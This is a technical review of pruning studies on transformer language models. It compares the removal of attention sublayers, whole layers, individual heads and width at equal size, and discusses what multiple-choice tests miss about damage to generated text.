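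Removing a quarter of all sublayers lowered Llama-3-70B's average on eight tests from 75.5% to 74.1% and Llama-3-8B's from 68.0% to 60.1%. It also raised the 8B model's perplexity from 11.3 to 23.1. Most of the deleted sublayers were attention sublayers. In the 70B model, they included every attention sublayer from layer 40 to layer 70, which left a single attention sublayer followed by more than 20 feed-forward sublayers. Zhang and colleagues could remove 34 of the 70B model's 80 attention sublayers while keeping 99% of its performance.

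Deleting a quarter of the whole layers of Llama-3-70B by Block Influence gave the same speed as the sublayer method but an average of 71.0%. The shortened models differed in size, because the sublayer method had removed only 13% of the weights. The method also provides only weak evidence that late sublayers are the most redundant, because for cuts of up to 40%, Zhang and colleagues considered only the last 60% of the sublayers to save time.

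Siddiqui and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about Mistral 7B, removing up to 33% of its attention sublayers with no loss on MMLU. In the same study, removing four feed-forward sublayers reduced the MMLU score from over 60% to under 30%, according to *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues, 2026). In experiments by He and colleagues, the same model still scored 61.7% after four were removed. The two groups probably removed different sublayers, which would mean that a few feed-forward sublayers are vital and others are not.

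The choice matters for attention too. Saikumar and Varghese included a control that most of these studies lack, deleting attention sublayers at random. They compared it with He and colleagues' similarity score and with a score of their own, which uses no text at all. For each attention sublayer they multiply the query and key matrices together and measure the size of the result:

$$m_l = \lVert W_{Q,l}\, W_{K,l}^\top \rVert_F$$

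The norm with subscript $F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If $m_l$ is small, every token gets nearly the same attention weight, so the sublayer can't select particular tokens. These are the perplexities on Wikipedia text for Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 attention sublayers.

| Attention sublayers removed | Random | Similarity score | Weights-only score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.51 | 6.35 | 6.30 |
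| 4 | 8.11 | 6.83 | 6.67 |
| 7 | 14.59 | 7.39 | 7.74 |
| 10 | 54.51 | 9.79 | 11.55 |
| 13 | 98.55 | 16.48 | 15.65 |

Attention sublayers are therefore not dispensable in general. Deleting ten at random ruins the model, while deleting ten chosen by the similarity score raises its loss by about 0.4 per token, and ten chosen by the weights-only score by about 0.6. The weights-only score uses no calibration text, yet it finds sublayers that are about as safe to delete. This is some evidence that certain attention sublayers are easy to remove because of the model's structure rather than the test, though perplexity on one dataset is a narrow check.

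### What multiple-choice tests miss

Most of these figures come from multiple-choice tests and perplexity, which can hide damage to generated text. He, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested text generation on Mistral-7B-Instruct in *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies*. The table gives scores in percent.

| Test | Intact | 8 attention sublayers removed | 8 feed-forward sublayers removed |
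|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, average of five | 69.3 | 69.8 | 64.3 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 48.4 | 36.2 | 0.0 |
| MBPP (programming) | 13.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| NarrativeQA (questions on stories) | 16.3 | 9.6 | 2.0 |
| NQ-Open (factual questions) | 27.9 | 20.9 | 2.0 |
| Generation, average of five | 22.3 | 13.2 | 0.8 |

The generation average includes HumanEval, another programming test, on which the intact model scored only 4.9%. Removing eight attention sublayers did not lower the multiple-choice score but cut the generation score by about 40%. Removing attention sublayers still did much less harm than removing feed-forward sublayers, but the claim that a quarter of Mistral's attention sublayers are redundant is true only for the multiple-choice tests. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 28 layers, solved a sample maths problem with four attention sublayers removed but wrote strings of digits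 with eight removed.

Part of their explanation concerns the final softmax. If a deletion changes the score of each token by $\Delta z$, the divergence between the intact model's predictions $p$ and the shortened model's predictions $q$ is approximately

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) \approx \frac{\mathrm{Var}_p(\Delta z)}{2T^2}$$

$T$ is the sampling temperature, normally 1, and the variance gives more weight to tokens with higher probability under the intact model. Raising all scores equally leaves the predictions unchanged, but changing the scores of likely tokens by different amounts changes them a lot. In multiple-choice prompts the answer letters were mostly unlikely tokens, and deletion disturbed their probabilities less. The shortened Qwen also drifted further from the intact one after the first generated token, as the two models began to continue from different text. This drift was observed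 on only one prompt, and Shrestha and colleagues' tests with one-digit sums show that a deletion can already do damage at the first token.

Attention removal can also do more harm than feed-forward removal. In tests by He and colleagues on E5-Mistral, which converts texts into vectors for search, removing eight attention sublayers lowered the average score on 13 retrieval tests from 58.9 to 53.4. Removing eight feed-forward sublayers lowered it only to 56.8, although this removed far more weights. Attention removal was worse on 12 of the 13 tests, possibly because summarising a document in one vector depends on collecting information from many tokens.

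Tropeano and colleagues deleted up to 16 attention sublayers from five models and found that calibration error, the average gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right, often rose even when accuracy did not fall. Accuracy could also jump. For example, deleting one attention sublayer from Llama-2-7B raised its score on Rotten Tomatoes, a test of labelling film reviews as positive or negative, from 62.3% to 78.0%. The deletion probably shifted a bias towards one of the labels, since losing a sublayer is unlikely to make a model better at reading reviews.

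None of these studies tested whether a model can still find a particular fact in a long document after losing attention sublayers. Saikumar and Varghese came closest, measuring Llama-3.1-8B's perplexity on full-length books. With four attention sublayers removed, the added loss was about 0.06 per token at both 4,000 and 64,000 tokens of context. With seven removed, chosen by the similarity score, it was 0.14 at the shorter length and 0.15 at the longer. These results suggest that ordinary prediction suffers little extra damage in long contexts, but few tokens in a book depend on a single detail thousands of words earlier, so the average could hide a failure of recall.

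Deleting attention sublayers may hurt performance on a recall test. *AttentionRetriever* (2026) reports that the attention sublayers that best pick out the relevant passage of a long document are mostly in the second half of the model, where these methods make most of their cuts. *Unlocking Structured Pruning for Reasoning Language Models via Attention-Preserving MLP Trimming* (2026) links better reasoning performance after pruning to preserving attention to earlier tokens, which its method does by shrinking only the feed-forward sublayers. An experimenter could test recall directly with little compute by hiding a number at different depths in a long text and asking for it before and after deleting the lowest-scoring attention sublayers. Deleting an equal number of randomly chosen attention sublayers would serve as a control.

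## Removing attention heads

Deleting a whole attention sublayer cannot show whether it needed every head or only one, but removing its heads individually can. Researchers began removing individual heads in 2019 from translation models and from BERT, a Google model that turns text into vectors for tasks such as classification.

### The first experiments

*Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (Michel, Levy and Neubig, 2019) tested a model that translates English into French and a version of BERT trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Each of the translation model's six layers has 16 heads for each of three kinds of attention: within the English sentence, within the French translation so far, and from the French to the English. The translation model has 288 heads in total, and BERT has 144, with 12 in each of its 12 layers.

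The first experiment zeroed one head at a time. The translation model uses 96 heads to read the English sentence, and only eight of them made a statistically significant difference to its BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations. For four of those eight, removing the head improved the score.

In "Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?", Michel et al. (2019) cut individual layers down to their single best head. In BERT, this did not significantly reduce accuracy for any layer. It also caused little loss in most of the translation model's layers, but leaving one head in the last layer of attention from the French output to the English input lowered BLEU by 13.6 points from 36.

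Each of these tests changed one layer and left the others intact. To remove heads from the whole model, Michel and colleagues needed a ranking. They multiplied the output of head $h$ by a gate $\xi_h$, which is 1 in the intact model and 0 if the head is missing, and measured how steeply the loss $L$ changes with the gate:

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x\left|\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial \xi_h}\right| = \mathbb{E}_x\left|H_h(x) \cdot \frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial H_h(x)}\right|$$

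The dot means multiplying the head's output by the gradient entry by entry and adding up the products, and $\mathbb{E}_x$ is an average over texts. A head scores high if its output is large and the loss is sensitive to it. One forward and one backward pass per batch of text scores all the heads, whereas testing them by deletion takes a separate run for each head. The absolute value matters because a head can help on some texts and hurt on others. If the slope is 0.3 on one text and −0.3 on another, the plain average is zero, but $I_h$ is 0.3.

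Like Jansen and colleagues' energy score for layers, $I_h$ is only a rough guide to the effect of full removal. If the loss on a text were $(1-\xi_h)^2$, the slope at $\xi_h = 1$ would be zero, but removing the head would add 1 to the loss.

"Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?" removed heads in steps of 10%, without retraining, starting with those that had the lowest $I_h$, a gradient-based estimate of how much removing a head changes the loss. Performance held until about 20% of the translation model's heads and 40% of BERT's were gone, then fell sharply. On three other classification tasks, BERT could lose 50% or 60%. Ranking heads by the measured effect of removing each one worked less well than $I_h$, probably because most single deletions change accuracy so little that the order is largely noise.

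Later accounts sometimes inflate these figures. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) credits the 2019 paper with showing that 70 to 90% of BERT's heads can be removed with minimal loss. The paper's highest figure for a whole model is 60%, on one task, and according to its introduction, most heads must stay to avoid catastrophic drops. The error may come from the one-head-per-layer test, which removed 92% of the heads in one BERT layer at a time.

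Heads seem to become unequal in importance during training. Michel and colleagues repeated the pruning on a smaller translation model after each pass through its training data. After the first and second passes, performance fell in proportion to the number of heads removed, regardless of their importance scores. From about the tenth pass, they could remove up to 40% of the heads and keep 85 to 90% of the original BLEU score.

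### Pruning while training

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, removed many more heads, because their method kept training the model as it pruned. Their translation models also had six layers and three kinds of attention, but eight heads per layer, for a total of 144. They started from a trained model and multiplied each head's output by a random gate $g_h$ between 0 and 1, which had some probability of being exactly 0. Training could shift that probability, and the loss included a charge for every head likely to stay:

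$$L = L_{\text{translation}} + \lambda \sum_h \bigl(1 - P(g_h = 0)\bigr)$$

The sum is the expected number of heads still switched on, and a larger $\lambda$ removes more of them. By the end of training, nearly every gate was almost always open or almost always closed, so the result was an ordinary transformer with fewer heads.

The researchers first pruned only the 48 heads that read the source sentence. In an English-to-Russian model, keeping 10 of them was enough to stay within 0.15 BLEU points of the original. On film subtitles, which are shorter and simpler, keeping four was enough to stay within 0.25 points.

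The last heads to be removed had recognisable functions. Some attended to the previous or next word at least 90% of the time. Others tracked grammar. One linked verbs to their objects correctly in 78% of cases, compared with 41% for a rule that always picks the most common distance between the two. A head in the first layer attended to the rarest words in the sentence. With 17 heads left, at least one head still performed each of these functions. With fewer, some heads that had tracked neighbouring words began to track grammar as well.

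This reshuffling limits what we can conclude about the original model. Ten heads can process English well enough after further training, but the other 38 may still have been useful before it. Michel and colleagues didn't retrain, so they measured how well the original model worked without some of its heads.

Voita and colleagues also pruned all three kinds of attention together, and trained models from scratch with the same number of heads in each layer as the pruned models. The table gives BLEU scores for the English-to-Russian models.

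| Heads left | Pruned from the trained model | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| 144 | 29.6 (intact) | – |
| 75 | 29.62 | 29.47 |
| 58 | 29.36 | 28.95 |
| 36 | 29.06 | 28.56 |
| 26 | 28.90 | 28.41 |

The pruned models always did better than models trained with fewer heads from the start. Extra heads therefore seem to help a model learn, even if the trained model can work without them.

### Thousands of heads in OPT-66B

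In *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2022) extended head-removal tests to a large language model, Meta's OPT-66B, which has 66 billion weights and 4,608 heads (64 layers of 72). They wanted to know which heads the model needs for in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from the prompt. For example, given "dogs → bark, lions → roar, ducks →", the model should continue with "quack".

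The experiments used 14 tasks, with zero, one or five solved examples in the prompt. Deleting thousands of heads one by one would have taken too long, so the researchers ranked the heads by the gradient score from 2019 and removed them 10% at a time, again without retraining. Average accuracy barely changed until about 70% of the heads were gone. Those heads hold 15.7 billion weights, almost a quarter of the model. Feed-forward sublayers were much harder to remove. Accuracy began to fall after 20% of them were deleted when the prompt had no examples, and after 10% when it had examples.

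Bansal and colleagues ranked the heads separately for each task, so the 70% figure describes a different smaller model for each. Their experiment on removing heads and feed-forward sublayers together is a better guide to what a single smaller model can do, because it used one ranking averaged over all the tasks. With no examples in the prompt, removing 70% of the heads and 20% of the feed-forward sublayers lowered average accuracy by 5 percentage points. Nearly all the tasks are multiple-choice or yes/no questions, which can miss damage to the text a model writes.

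OPT-66B may have had an unusually large number of redundant heads. Bansal and colleagues suggest that large models of the time were undertrained, and a model trained on more text might use more of its heads.

### The head test in ShortGPT

In the first version of ShortGPT, Men and colleagues tested heads as well as layers, deleting each head in turn and plotting perplexity and MMLU score against its index. They described the models' redundancy in width as "comparable to their redundancy in depth", but found that it had no discernible pattern and varied between models, which they tentatively attributed to symmetry among the heads.

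This does not fit well with the paper's conclusion that redundancy is mostly in depth. The paper bases that conclusion on a different comparison, between removing layers and shrinking them by other methods.

The description also leaves unclear what they removed. The figure's caption mentions removing a single head from the model, while the text describes removing each head from "the multi-head attention mechanism". In Llama-2-7B, one head out of 1,024 holds 0.03% of the weights, and a small effect from deleting it would be little evidence of how many heads could be removed together. If they instead removed the head with the same number from all 32 layers, each test deleted 1% of the weights. A single layer holds 3%, so either way the head deletions were smaller than the layer deletions they resemble in the plots.

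The lack of a pattern is what the arithmetic of attention predicts. A sublayer's output is the sum of its heads' outputs, and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. For any reordering $\pi$ of the 32 heads,

$$\sum_{h=1}^{32} H_h = \sum_{h=1}^{32} H_{\pi(h)}$$

Suppose someone swaps the query, key, value and output matrices of heads 3 and 7. The model makes exactly the same predictions, but any peak at position 3 in the plot moves to position 7. Each layer of Llama-2-7B has about $2.6 \times 10^{35}$ equivalent orderings. Training starts all the heads from the same kind of random weights, so nothing makes head 3 more likely than head 7 to take on a particular job. (In models whose heads share keys and values, a head can change places only within its group, but whole groups can also swap.)

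Head 3 of one layer has no special connection to head 3 of the next, so removing the same-numbered head from every layer amounts to removing one arbitrary head from each.

Layers cannot be reordered as freely as the heads within a layer, because each layer works on the output of those before it. A plot of damage against layer number can therefore have a meaningful shape, but a plot of damage against head number should look like noise, even if a few heads are vital. A more useful plot sorts the heads by score or groups them by layer. Bansal and colleagues grouped the heads of OPT-66B by layer and found that the important ones clustered in the middle of the model.

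### Heads that attend to the first token

A head's attention weights must add up to one for every token, even when the text contains nothing relevant to the head. In that case, many heads put most of the weight on the first token, and researchers call them sink heads. The first token is often a start marker that is the same for every text, which makes it a convenient target because it carries no information about the text.

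Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, gave each head a sink score, which is the average weight that its tokens place on the first one:

$$S_h = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} P_h[t, 1]$$

$P_h$ is the head's table of attention weights and $T$ is the length of the text in tokens. A head that spreads its attention evenly scores 0.52 on a text of four tokens but less than 0.01 on a text of 1,000, so it makes sense to compare scores only at similar lengths.

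One study removed single heads from Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B and measured accuracy on MMLU. Removing a head with a high sink score rarely changed accuracy. Removing one with a low score sometimes did, especially in Gemma, which has only 272 heads compared with Llama's 1,024. The heads with high scores were mostly in later layers. Llama also had some in its early layers, and removing them occasionally lowered accuracy, so the score is a less reliable guide in early layers.

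*Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) analyzes a simplified mathematical model in which any head not needed to pick out the relevant token must still attend to something else. In some versions of the model, the number of heads that can be removed with little loss is close to the total number of heads minus the number of hidden features in the data. With 16 heads and four features, about 12 could be removed.

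Sok and colleagues then zeroed the heads with the highest sink scores, except those in the first and last layers. This table shows the test scores, in percent, before and after they removed one eighth of the heads. The multiple-choice column shows the average of eight tests.

| Model | Multiple choice | GSM8K (school maths) | HumanEval (programming) | TriviaQA (factual questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
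| Gemma-3-4B | 64.8 → 64.1 | 39.2 → 26.3 | 34.8 → 34.1 | 60.5 → 58.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.3 → 66.9 | 49.1 → 44.5 | 36.6 → 32.9 | 70.4 → 63.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64.9 → 64.3 | 86.1 → 31.7 | 75.0 → 54.3 | 44.2 → 37.6 |

Multiple-choice scores hardly moved, but Qwen lost almost two thirds of its score on school maths. Heads that look unimportant on MMLU can still matter when the model has to write out a solution. Removing a quarter of Llama's heads raised its perplexity on Wikipedia text from 7.7 to 20.6, although its multiple-choice average fell only to 63.1%. A rival method that ranks heads by the size of their weights and inputs did less damage to perplexity, which rose to 10.8, but more to the multiple-choice average, which fell to 57.2%.

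Some of the rise in perplexity might be avoided by replacing a removed head's output with its mean instead of zero. If every text begins with the same marker, the first token's vector in the residual stream is the same in every text, because that token can attend only to itself. A head that puts all its weight on the first token therefore adds the same vector everywhere, which zeroing removes and mean ablation would keep. Sok and colleagues deliberately made no such correction, so that the results would reflect only their choice of heads.

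### Zeroing most of the heads in GPT-2-XL

Among recent studies, *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) made the largest cut. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro removed 729 of the 1,200 heads in GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-weight relative of GPT-2-small, and the model then predicted Wikipedia text better. As in the 2019 translation study, they trained a gate for each head, but they froze the model's weights, so the remaining heads could not learn new functions. The training objective penalised open gates and any loss above the intact model's. They trained for 1,000 steps and kept the gates from the step with the best result on its batch of text.

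They also tested whether the model could still recite its training data. They collected passages that the intact model had memorised, gave the model the first 16, 32 or 50 tokens, and counted how often it reproduced the next 16, 32 or 50 exactly.

| GPT-2-XL | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Recited, 16 tokens | Recited, 32 tokens | Recited, 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 10.08 | 5,590 | 5,540 | 4,800 |
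| 729 chosen heads zeroed | 9.16 | 315 | 473 | 1,103 |
| 729 random heads zeroed | 146.82 | 140 | 330 | 910 |

Removing the chosen heads cut recitation of 32-token passages by 91.5% and of 50-token passages by 77%, and the model remained usable, with a perplexity of 9. Removing random heads, averaged over five runs, reduced recitation even further, but only because it made the model unusable, with a perplexity of 147. The gap in perplexity shows how much the heads differ in importance.

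Some of the 729 heads may be useful for text unlike Wikipedia, even though removing them improved perplexity. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro chose the heads using Wikipedia text and measured perplexity on other Wikipedia text, and switching heads on and off to suit one kind of writing is a mild form of fine-tuning. When they chose heads using LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, they got a different set of 558, and removing these raised LAMBADA accuracy from 61.3% to 61.5%. They report results for each pruned model only on the dataset used to choose its heads.

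The drop in recitation could also come from a fairly small change, because errors compound over 32 tokens. A model that matched each token independently with 92.6% probability would complete 8.5% of memorised passages, which is the observed rate. Pruning did affect memorised text more than other text, though. The gap between the scores of the two most likely next tokens, a measure of the model's confidence, fell from 7.68 to 3.86 on memorised passages and from 2.02 to 1.76 on others.

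Two larger models gave similar results. Removing 396 of the 1,024 heads in Pythia-2.8B and 374 of the 1,024 in Pythia-6.9B slightly improved perplexity on Wikipedia text. Recitation of 32-token passages fell by more than 80% in both models.

### Heads that matter for one skill

Averaging loss over all kinds of text can hide the importance of a head that one skill depends on. Suppose removing a head raises the loss by 1 nat on 1% of tokens and leaves the rest unchanged. The average loss then rises by only 0.01, which would raise a perplexity of 8.00 to 8.08. On a test made up entirely of the affected tokens, perplexity would rise by a factor of 2.7.

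Induction heads, the best-known example, look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever came after it. If a text has mentioned "Marie Curie" and the model has just read "Marie" again, the head attends to "Curie" and makes it a more likely next token. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) studied models of up to 13 billion weights and hypothesized that these heads drive in-context learning.

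Bansal and colleagues looked for heads in OPT-66B that find earlier occurrences of a token. They gave the model random token sequences that repeat, so it could predict the second half only by copying. A small set of heads, all in the later half of the model, was good at finding the earlier occurrence. These heads overlapped with the ones that mattered on the 14 tasks. When the researchers removed the least important heads first, the model kept most of its total ability to find earlier occurrences until about 40% of the heads were gone.

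Later work disputes how central induction heads are. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* compares them with function-vector heads, whose outputs encode the task shown by the examples in the prompt. In ablations on 12 models, learning from a few examples relied mainly on function-vector heads, especially in the larger models. A researcher who tested only for copying could mistake function-vector heads for redundant ones.

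Other skills also depend on small groups of heads. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, removing five chosen heads from Llama-3.1-8B reduced its performance on school maths far more than removing five random ones. Kadem and Zheng describe a 2025 experiment by Basile and colleagues in which removing heads associated with countries worsened answers to geography questions but not to questions on other subjects.

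Retrieval heads find a particular fact far back in a long text and copy it into the answer. Head removal is likely to delete them, since few tokens in ordinary text require that kind of search. Sok and colleagues found weak evidence of this when they tested models on long documents after removing an eighth of the heads. Llama-3.1-8B kept its score on questions about scientific papers. On questions that combine several documents, it dropped from 0.108 to 0.093 and Qwen3-4B dropped from 0.128 to 0.084. These scores run from 0 to 1, so the intact models were already answering badly and had little retrieval ability to lose.

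Removing one head at a time can understate how much that head does, because later heads sometimes compensate for the missing one. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) cites work with learned gates as further evidence that a head's effect depends on the context and on which other heads are present.

Bansal and colleagues tested whether different tasks need the same heads in OPT-66B by removing heads according to one task's ranking of head importance and measuring accuracy on another. With half the heads removed, accuracy on three tasks was almost unaffected, whichever ranking they used. Removing 70% according to the ranking from ReCoRD, a reading-comprehension task, sharply reduced accuracy on two commonsense tests, COPA and WinoGrande. The top 30% of heads for ReCoRD included 71% of the top 30% for COPA, so the two lists differed by about 400 heads, and losing those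 was enough to cause the drop. The drop was smaller with one solved example in the prompt and disappeared with five.

They also tested the ranking averaged over all 14 tasks on two tasks outside that set. On MathQA, a set of maths problems, accuracy stayed within one or two points of what MathQA's own ranking achieved. On LAMBADA, the averaged ranking did noticeably worse than LAMBADA's own.

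## Comparing layer removal with head and width removal at equal size

Bansal and colleagues removed 70% of the heads in OPT-66B before accuracy fell much, and Gromov and colleagues removed nearly half the layers of Llama-2-70B. A layer has far more parameters than a head, so the two figures can't be compared directly.

### What to hold equal

One layer of Llama-2-7B consists of the attention matrices, the feed-forward matrices and two norms, which together hold

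$$4 \times 4096^2 + 3 \times 4096 \times 11008 + 2 \times 4096 = 202{,}383{,}360$$

weights. A head has four matrices of 4,096 by 128, or 2,097,152 weights, so one layer weighs as much as 96.5 heads.

Nine layers, the number that Men and colleagues usually removed from this model, have about as many parameters as 869 of its 1,024 heads. Eleven layers have more parameters than all the heads combined, so an experimenter who wants to match a cut of a third of the layers has to remove feed-forward units or stream dimensions too. In Llama 3.1 8B, where query heads share keys and values, one layer has as many parameters as 208 single query heads, or about 42 complete groups of four.

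A second option is to hold computation equal. For each new token, the model multiplies once by every weight in a layer. Each head also does 256 multiplications for every earlier token, 128 to compare a query with a key and 128 to add in a value. With $t$ earlier tokens, the ratio of a layer's multiplications to a head's is

$$r(t) = \frac{202.4 \times 10^6 + 32 \times 256\,t}{2.1 \times 10^6 + 256\,t}$$

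On this basis, one layer is equivalent to 96.5 heads at the start of a text and 75 after 4,096 tokens, the limit of Llama 2's context. Each head therefore counts for more than it does when only weights are compared, and the difference grows with the length of the text.

The third option, equal measured speed, is hard to predict from the other two. Kim and colleagues timed LLaMA-7B, the first-generation model with the same dimensions, as it wrote 128 tokens on one Nvidia H100 processor. The intact model took 2.4 seconds. Cutting its depth by 20% reduced the time to 1.9 seconds, but cutting its width by 20% with LLM-Pruner increased it to 3.0 seconds. When a model writes one text at a time, fetching weights from memory takes longer than the arithmetic, and a narrower model makes just as many fetches. Width methods also often leave feed-forward sublayers with dimensions that aren't divisible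 by eight, which adds to the delay because these processors work best on multiples of eight.

Comparing models with the same number of weights is the natural way to test a claim about redundancy, though equal speed matters more to someone who pays for computing time. Most published comparisons match the number of weights, and some also report speed.

Kim and colleagues' 35% cut of LLaMA-7B shows what an equal-weight pair looks like. Their depth-cut model keeps 21 of 32 layers at full size. Wanda-sp, a width method that scores weights by their size and the size of their inputs, keeps all 32 layers but leaves each with 21 of its 32 heads and 7,156 of its 11,008 feed-forward units. The depth cut removes

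$$11 \times 202.4 \text{ million} = 2.23 \text{ billion}$$

weights, and the width cut removes

$$32 \times (11 \times 2.097 \text{ million} + 3852 \times 12{,}288) = 2.25 \text{ billion}$$

The two cuts match in size to within about 1%. However, only a third of the width cut comes from heads, so this comparison would mostly test the removal of feed-forward units.

### How ShortGPT's claim changed

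A table in the 2024 preprint of ShortGPT compares ShortGPT and LaCo, which shorten a model by removing or merging layers, with LLM-Pruner and SliceGPT, which shrink the layers. The two depth methods kept more of the original scores, which Men and colleagues interpreted as "implying that the model exhibits more redundancy in depth than in width". They took the rival methods' scores from the LaCo paper instead of rerunning those methods, and used the same models, tests and cut sizes.

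The 2025 published version keeps the comparison but drops the inference. Men and colleagues now write only that reducing layers outperforms reducing embedding dimensions in multiple-choice tasks. They also added a table of generation tests, with quite different results. The next table gives retention in percent for cuts of about a quarter, averaged over eleven multiple-choice tests and three generation tests.

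| Model and kind of test | LLM-Pruner (width) | SliceGPT (width) | LaCo (depth) | ShortGPT (depth) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, multiple choice | 73.2 | 69.8 | 80.4 | 87.5 |
| Llama-2-7B, generation | 65.7 | 62.9 | 62.4 | 50.1 |
| Llama-2-13B, multiple choice | 69.5 | 63.9 | 85.8 | 91.6 |
| Llama-2-13B, generation | 56.5 | 39.7 | 53.8 | 57.5 |

ShortGPT clearly does best on multiple choice, even after accounting for how plain retention overstates the performance of models that score close to guessing. On generation, it ranks last on the 7B model and first by one point on the 13B model.

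The generation rows favour width removal less than they seem to, however. All four pruned 7B models score below 3.4 on GSM8K, the school maths test, against 15.69 for the intact model. ShortGPT ranks last because of StrategyQA, a yes/no test on which it scored 30.3 and LLM-Pruner 44.2, but the intact model is near chance on that test. On the other two tests, the averages are 7.2 for LaCo, 6.4 for ShortGPT, 6.1 for LLM-Pruner and 4.1 for SliceGPT, against 17.1 for the intact model. All four methods severely damaged generation, and the table doesn't support a confident ranking of them.

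### What the width methods removed

Neither LLM-Pruner nor SliceGPT removes heads alone. LLM-Pruner removes heads and feed-forward units together, using gradients to choose them. SliceGPT removes dimensions of the residual stream. It uses principal component analysis to find the directions in which the stream varies most, rotates the weight matrices to align with them, and cuts off the directions with the least variance. Men and colleagues describe both methods as reducing embedding dimensions, which fits SliceGPT better than LLM-Pruner.

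LLM-Pruner also normally includes recovery training, but Men and colleagues omitted it for fairness because ShortGPT had none either. This is a reasonable way to compare the damage from each cut, but it gives little evidence about which finished model would be better.

They added an appendix with comparisons under the original settings of each rival. On LLaMA-7B, LLM-Pruner averaged 56.8% on seven tests after a 20% cut, and ShortGPT averaged 58.1% after a 21.9% cut. The intact model scored 63.3%. On LLaMA-13B, the scores were 61.8% and 62.0%. Depth's lead is far smaller here than in the main table, and on the 7B model nearly all of it comes from one test:

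| LLaMA-7B | LLM-Pruner (%) | ShortGPT (%) | ShortGPT's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 59.4 | 68.3 | 8.9 |
| PIQA | 75.6 | 72.3 | −3.3 |
| HellaSwag | 65.3 | 61.7 | −3.6 |
| WinoGrande | 61.3 | 63.8 | 2.4 |
| ARC, easy questions | 59.2 | 60.2 | 1.0 |
| ARC, hard questions | 37.1 | 39.0 | 1.9 |
| OpenBookQA | 39.8 | 41.6 | 1.8 |

Without BoolQ, the two methods score within a tenth of a point of each other. LLM-Pruner scores 59.4% on BoolQ, below the 62% that always answering "yes" would get, so its score probably reflects a shifted bias more than lost reading ability.

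The appendix comparison with SliceGPT is harder to use because some of the entries look like copying errors. On Llama-2-13B, ShortGPT leads at every size, for instance 65.6% to 58.9% after a 25% cut. On Llama-2-70B, SliceGPT leads by less than a point at 20% and 25%, and ShortGPT leads by seven points at 30%. The suspect entries include SliceGPT's scores at a 20% cut, which are identical to two decimal places for the 7B and 13B models on four of the five tests. ShortGPT's PIQA and easy ARC scores for the 70B model also match at all three cut sizes. Matches across different models and tests can hardly be chance, so the averages aren't reliable enough to settle a one-point gap.

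### Why beating a width method is weak evidence

Suppose all the scores were correct. The inference from "ShortGPT beat LLM-Pruner" to "depth is more redundant than width" would still have a gap in it. Write $\mathcal{W}$ for all the width cuts of a given size and $\Delta(S)$ for the damage from cut $S$. Any particular method only gives an upper limit on the damage that a width cut has to cause:

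$$\min_{S \in \mathcal{W}} \Delta(S) \le \Delta(S_{\text{LLM-Pruner}})$$

The damage from LLM-Pruner's cut is an upper limit on the damage from the best width cut of the same size, and ShortGPT's result gives the same kind of limit for depth. Comparing them shows which method chose better, but the best width cut could still do much less damage than LLM-Pruner's. Width methods also have a harder search, because they choose among hundreds of thousands of heads and units instead of 32 layers.

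Men and colleagues speculate that layer removal does well because removing any single deep layer changes so little that the importance of anything smaller is hard to judge. If that is right, the width methods did worse partly because they ranked their units badly, and the result reflects the scoring methods as much as where the redundancy lies.

In Kim and colleagues' experiments, results depended heavily on the method used, for both width and depth cuts. After a 35% width cut of LLaMA-7B without retraining, Wanda-sp averaged 36.9% on seven commonsense tests, about chance. FLAP, which scores units by how much their activity fluctuates, averaged 52.7% under the same conditions. Depth methods varied as much. Kim and colleagues' Taylor score, which multiplies each weight by the slope of the loss and adds up the absolute values over a layer, wrongly rates the early layers as unimportant. After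 a 20% cut and recovery training, pruning with this score left a model with a perplexity of 3,632 on Wikipedia text. Sparing the first four and last two layers while using the same score brought the perplexity down to 20.2.

### When both kinds of cut get recovery training

Kim and colleagues used the same recovery training after LLM-Pruner and after their own layer removal, which makes their comparison fairer than ShortGPT's. They used LoRA, which trains small added matrices, on 50,000 examples of instructions and answers. The table lists perplexity on Wikipedia text and average accuracy on the seven commonsense tests for LLaMA-7B.

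| Cut | Method | Perplexity | Accuracy (%) | Seconds for 128 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Intact | 12.6 | 66.3 | 2.4 |
| 20% | Width, LLM-Pruner | 17.6 | 61.8 | 3.0 |
| 20% | Depth, layers scored by perplexity | 17.7 | 61.9 | 1.9 |
| 20% | Depth, layers scored by Taylor with protected ends | 20.2 | 63.5 | 1.9 |
| 35% | Width, LLM-Pruner | 24.2 | 55.5 | 2.9 |
| 35% | Depth, layers scored by perplexity | 23.1 | 55.2 | 1.6 |
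| 35% | Depth, layers scored by Taylor with protected ends | 33.2 | 55.4 | 1.6 |

At equal size, removing width and removing depth give about the same quality. The choice of layer score makes more difference than the choice between width and depth. The same holds for Vicuna-13B, a chat model, at 21% and 37% removal. The depth-cut models are much faster, but they were timed on one text at a time, the case that most favors depth removal.

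Layer removal looks worse when the cuts are larger. Kim and colleagues removed 45% and 60% of Vicuna-7B with each method and again fine-tuned the pruned models with LoRA. LLM-Pruner's models scored 50.1% and 44.3%, against 47.0% and 40.1% for layer removal. Chance is about 36%, so the larger cut removed most of either model's advantage over guessing.

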